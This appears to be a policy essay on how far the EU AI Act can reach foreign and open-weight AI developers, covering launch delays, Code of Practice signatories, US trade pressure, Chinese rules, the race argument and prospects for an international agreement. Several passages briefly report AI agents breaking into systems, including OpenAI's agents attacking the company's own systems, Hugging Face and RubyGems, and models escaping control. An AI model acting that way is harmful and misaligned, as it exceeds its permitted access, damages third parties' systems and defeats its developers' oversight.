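Most frontier models come from companies in the United States and China, and no European law can halt a training run in either country. The EU can only set conditions for selling in its own market of about 450 million people. This gives it a lot of leverage over a company that earns billions there, but very little over one that publishes its weights for free.

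### How the AI Act reaches foreign companies

Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* points out that American companies that want to sell there must therefore meet the EU's testing and reporting duties regardless of US policy. It compares these duties with a US rule that required some developers to report safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order behind that rule in January 2025, but the European duties still apply.

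Article 54 requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Some firms sell this service, including the one that Mätzler founded.

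The representative gives the AI Office a contact but little leverage. The Act's fines fall on providers, and the Commission can collect them through national courts only where a provider has assets in the EU. Courts elsewhere rarely enforce another government's penalties. Google has to take a fine seriously because it has offices and customers all over Europe, but a developer with no European staff or paying customers could ignore one and lose almost nothing.

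Foreign developers can also opt out. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to another American company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Europe. The developer generally still counts as the model's provider under the Act, as the law firm Freshfields explains. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU, the app maker becomes the model's provider.

This stops developers from using middlemen to avoid the Act, but it can give the duties to a company that cannot fulfil them. The app maker did not train the model, does not know what data went into it and probably cannot test a version without safeguards. If it is a start-up with €2 million in annual sales, the maximum fine of €15 million is 7.5 times that. A careful start-up would choose another model. The exclusion would then keep the original model out of one European product without affecting how the developer trains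 it.

### AI products that reached Europe late

Companies often blame European law for late product launches. The best evidence on how often launches are delayed comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI study of 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7% reached the UK later or not at all. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% for the EU and 15% for the UK.

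The researchers tentatively judged regulation to be the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases they found. The usual obstacle was data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data, and models that handle images, audio or video had more difficulty than text models. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

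GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. However, its data include only ten months in which the Act's duties for model providers applied, and end before the Commission could enforce those duties. Delays had also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies withheld no publicly released model from the EU or the UK. Even the best-known delay was partial. European users waited 71 days for the web app of Claude 3 Opus, the highest-ranked model at the time, but European developers could build on the model from the first day.

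The causes vary widely from case to case. The table draws on Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*, Taylor Wessing (2024), Fortune (2025), PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026).

| Product | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's multimodal Llama model, 2024 | Meta withheld it from the EU | Meta blamed "unpredictable" regulation, and data protection was the law in dispute |
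| Meta's facial recognition for checking identity, 2024 | Meta left the EU, the UK, Texas and Illinois out of its tests | Unfinished talks with regulators in all four places |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora, 2024 | Still missing from the EU and UK in January 2025 | Fortune blamed the legal environment in general |
| Apple's Siri AI, September 2026 | Apple left it out of EU iPhones | The Digital Markets Act's duty to open features to rival assistants |
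| OpenAI's "dots" agent, September 2026 | European Plus and Pro subscribers got access in December | PYMNTS reported no reason |

Apple and the Commission disagree about who caused the Siri delay. Apple says that opening the assistant to competitors would endanger users' private data, and it asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. The Commission refused, and a spokesperson said the decision to withhold the product was "Apple's and Apple's only". ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reports that Apple also held it back in China, while British users got it. Apple made nearly 27% of its sales in Europe last year, so a company may not adapt its product for Europe even if it does a lot of business there.

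None of these disputes concerned dangerous capabilities. If one did, a late release might be what the law intended. But a model withheld from Europe would still run elsewhere, and an agent that escaped from an American data centre could still break into European servers. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes says AI systems attacked European IT systems this year.

### Whether European safeguards apply elsewhere

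A company sometimes applies the strictest country's rule everywhere, because that costs less than maintaining two versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Her examples included EU rules on chemicals and privacy. The effect depends on the product being hard to split by region.

Some of the AI Act's duties are very hard to apply only in Europe. A developer tests one set of weights for dangerous capabilities, so the results are the same for every customer, and it cannot secure those weights against theft for Europeans alone. But filters and labels are part of the service around the model, so a company can turn them on in one country and off in another.

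Direct comparisons of a model's safeguards inside and outside Europe are scarce, but two cases fit this division. OpenAI uses one governance framework for both the EU Code and California's SB 53, so at least part of its risk process is the same in both places. X combined global and local limits after its chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. In January 2026 it announced that it would block some of this image editing for all users, and block more only in places where the images were illegal. The Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok the same month, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

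The duties that matter most for dangerous capabilities are therefore the most likely to benefit people outside Europe. That holds only while the developer wants to sell the model in the EU, so it does not hold for a model meant only for internal use.

### Companies that did not sign the Code

The signatories of the Code of Practice include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. According to PPC Land, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

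A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Mätzler reports that the AI Office expects providers to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way. Signatories get more trust under the Commission's guidelines, while other providers can expect more requests for information and have to explain themselves in more detail, as Christoph notes.

A non-signatory does have some advantage in a dispute. The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but Article 55 requires only a report "without undue delay". A signatory has to define risk tiers for loss of control, while Meta could argue that Article 55 allows a quite different method. The Commission would then have to persuade a court that the method was inadequate, probably by citing the Code as evidence of good practice. If Meta won, the signatories would have little reason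 to keep promises stricter than the law requires.

### Pressure against strict enforcement

The Trump administration treats European digital rules as a trade barrier. In February 2025 the president signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. That December the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named Mistral among the possible targets. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who championed much of the EU's digital legislation, from entering the country. These disputes were mainly about online platforms, but the Commission officials who enforce the AI Act work under the same threats.

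Washington also controls Europe's access to the models themselves. After the forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. The Commission needs American models for its own cyber defence, so it has a reason to avoid a dispute with Washington.

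European companies also press for leniency. In July 2025, more than 40 of the largest signed a letter asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the AI Act. Most of them buy frontier models rather than build them, so they worry about losing access. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), GovAI researcher John Lidiard said that policymakers should consider delays to model access when they design and apply AI rules.

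This lobbying has had mixed results. The EU postponed its high-risk rules but not the Commission's powers over model providers. The pressure is more likely to affect which cases the Commission opens and how large its fines are, and outsiders can rarely prove why a regulator held back.

### Why open weights escape a recall

The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from writing technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, and foreign providers of these models don't have to appoint a representative. They all still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. PPC Land reports that a developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it collects users' personal data for anything other than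 security.

These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers owe the full set of duties whether the weights are open or closed. But an efficient model can stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for that class. Its developer could publish it free of charge from China, without a representative in the EU, and still comply with the Act unless the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk.

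The Commission can order the recall of an open model, but the order would do very little, because nobody holds a complete list of the copies. Users can also keep a flawed version after the provider releases a fix.

European regulators met this problem when DeepSeek launched in January 2025. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that the launch led to investigations in 13 jurisdictions and that Italy banned the app within 72 hours, yet anyone could still download the weights. CEPS concludes that the duty to appoint a representative means little for a file that people copy freely. Italy acted under data protection law, months before the AI Act's duties for models began, so the episode did not test the Act, but no legal basis would have let Italy delete the copies.

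CEPS would put duties on the platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. This would help against careless use, since most companies download from the main platforms and would notice if a model disappeared. But a determined attacker would look for a copy elsewhere. For an open model that could cause a catastrophe, the time to intervene is before publication, when the developer still has the only copy.

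### How far behind the open models are

A restriction on a closed model can protect people only until an equivalent open model is released, which CEPS assumes happens about six months after the closed model's release. CEPS cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the leading score is around 1,500, that gap is about 50 points, and users would prefer the closed model in about 57% of comparisons.

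Arena mostly measures how much people like a chatbot's answers, which is a poor guide to whether the model can hack a bank. Measures of the gap in months are more useful. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In September, Trump claimed an American lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though he had reasons to exaggerate.

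Counting from the announcement of Mythos in April 2026, a seven-month lag would put a Chinese equivalent in November 2026, and an eighteen-month lag would put it in October 2027. A hospital securing its network would either have run out of time or have almost a year left. The figures from Stanford and Epoch AI predate the autumn's releases, including GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2, which may have widened the gap.

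Distillation may explain part of China's progress. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had already responded to the complaint in talks that July by calling distillation a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

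An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying, any American limit that slows the models they copy will slow them too.

### China's own rules

Chinese developers also work under legal limits, though these mostly concern the content a service may show the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, prohibit content that threatens state power or national unity, among other things. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities, a process that resembles prior approval.

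China's interim measures on generative AI contain no compute threshold and no duty to test for dangerous capabilities. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the measures don't restrict their training or internal use. Under Article 20, the authorities can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules, which is feasible because China already filters its internet.

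The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of open models, but it is not binding. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger risk assessment and supervision of AI without setting a threshold at which development must stop.

### The race argument

Opponents of strict limits argue that a country that holds back its own developers simply hands the lead to somebody less careful. The full argument has four premises:

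1. A limit slows the developers it covers.
2. Developers outside its reach keep up their pace.
3. They therefore catch up and take the lead.
4. Their lead would be more dangerous than whatever the limit prevented.

Many rules barely slow developers. A developer can report incidents, admit outside evaluators and isolate its test environments while it continues training. Protecting model weights helps a developer keep its lead, because a rival that steals them can catch up quickly. The EU's AI Act applies to every company that sells there, so it gives Chinese sellers no advantage over American ones in that market. Long waiting periods and caps on training, however, do slow developers.

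The pace of Chinese developers depends partly on American decisions because these developers need advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China's own chips were probably "many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres in other countries.

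But the controls might not last. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in an interview that the US could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years. Anthropic's fairly small training runs of 2026 also suggest that chip controls restrict developers less as training becomes more efficient.

Whether rivals overtake depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. The first two delays in the table below, two and five months, are the lowest and highest of Lifland's median estimates for a 60-to-90-day waiting period. The table assumes that rivals keep a constant pace.

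| Delay caused by the limit | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 12 months | Lead of 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 months left | 10 months left | 16 months left |
| 5 months | 2 months left | 7 months left | 13 months left |
| 12 months | 5 months behind | Level | 6 months left |

A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would use up part of a lead of any of these sizes, and a year-long pause could use up all of it. If rivals depend on distillation, the real loss would be smaller than the table suggests. But if AI research is speeding up, giving up a month of lead means losing more capability than it used to.

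Whether a rival's lead would be worse than the original danger depends partly on how one judges the governments involved. The Straits Times reports that Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That is a serious reason to want the lead, since a hostile state could do great harm with a strong hacking model. It is a weaker reason to tolerate misalignment, because a model that escapes control endangers its own developer first. OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own systems as well as Hugging Face.

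Delay also gives defenders time, if they use it, as Anthropic's partners could with Mythos. CEPS complains that early access went to companies like Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which were already large enough to be involved, while the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking to be included. A delay would be more useful if smaller organisations and public services could use it too.

The race argument is therefore a strong objection to a long pause in one country, and it also counts against a strict cap that only one country enforces. It does little to weaken the case for duties to test models, contain them and protect their weights, and a leader can wait a short time without losing its lead.

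### What an international agreement would need

Only a few countries would have to take part at first. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, and Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply much of the technology for making advanced chips. An agreement among these six could cover almost every company able to train a frontier model, though it would be hard to reach.

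The parties would need to limit the same thing, measure it in the same way and let outsiders check it, using the methods described in the previous section. American chip controls give the United States something to offer in return for Chinese limits, but they also make an agreement harder to reach, because China will hesitate to sign a treaty that seems designed to preserve its disadvantage. The agreement would also need a rule on publishing model weights, because a dangerous model that one country allows its companies to release is soon available in all of them. It should also specify what happens after a breach. If each party could resume training once an inspector confirmed that another had cheated, a country would risk less by joining.

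There is very little international cooperation on such limits. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments scheduled an exchange for November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

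The incident channel could still be useful. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack, and a quick message could have prevented retaliation. But governments can only pass on what companies have noticed. Outside researchers traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI only after four months.

According to Bessent, when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, so nobody can check what either side promised. VOA also reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

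The EU is trying again for a wider agreement. Uuk reports that the EU hopes Trump's losses in the midterms will make one easier, and that Virkkunen is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, which the open letter asks EU leaders to support. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them. If the new body worked the same way, it could spread good practice but could not stop a training run.

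Technical cooperation has advanced further. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is developing common ways to test models, as Christoph describes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but sets no limit on model capabilities. A shared test would be a more practical starting point for a limit, because the United States and China cannot agree on a threshold until they agree on how to measure it.
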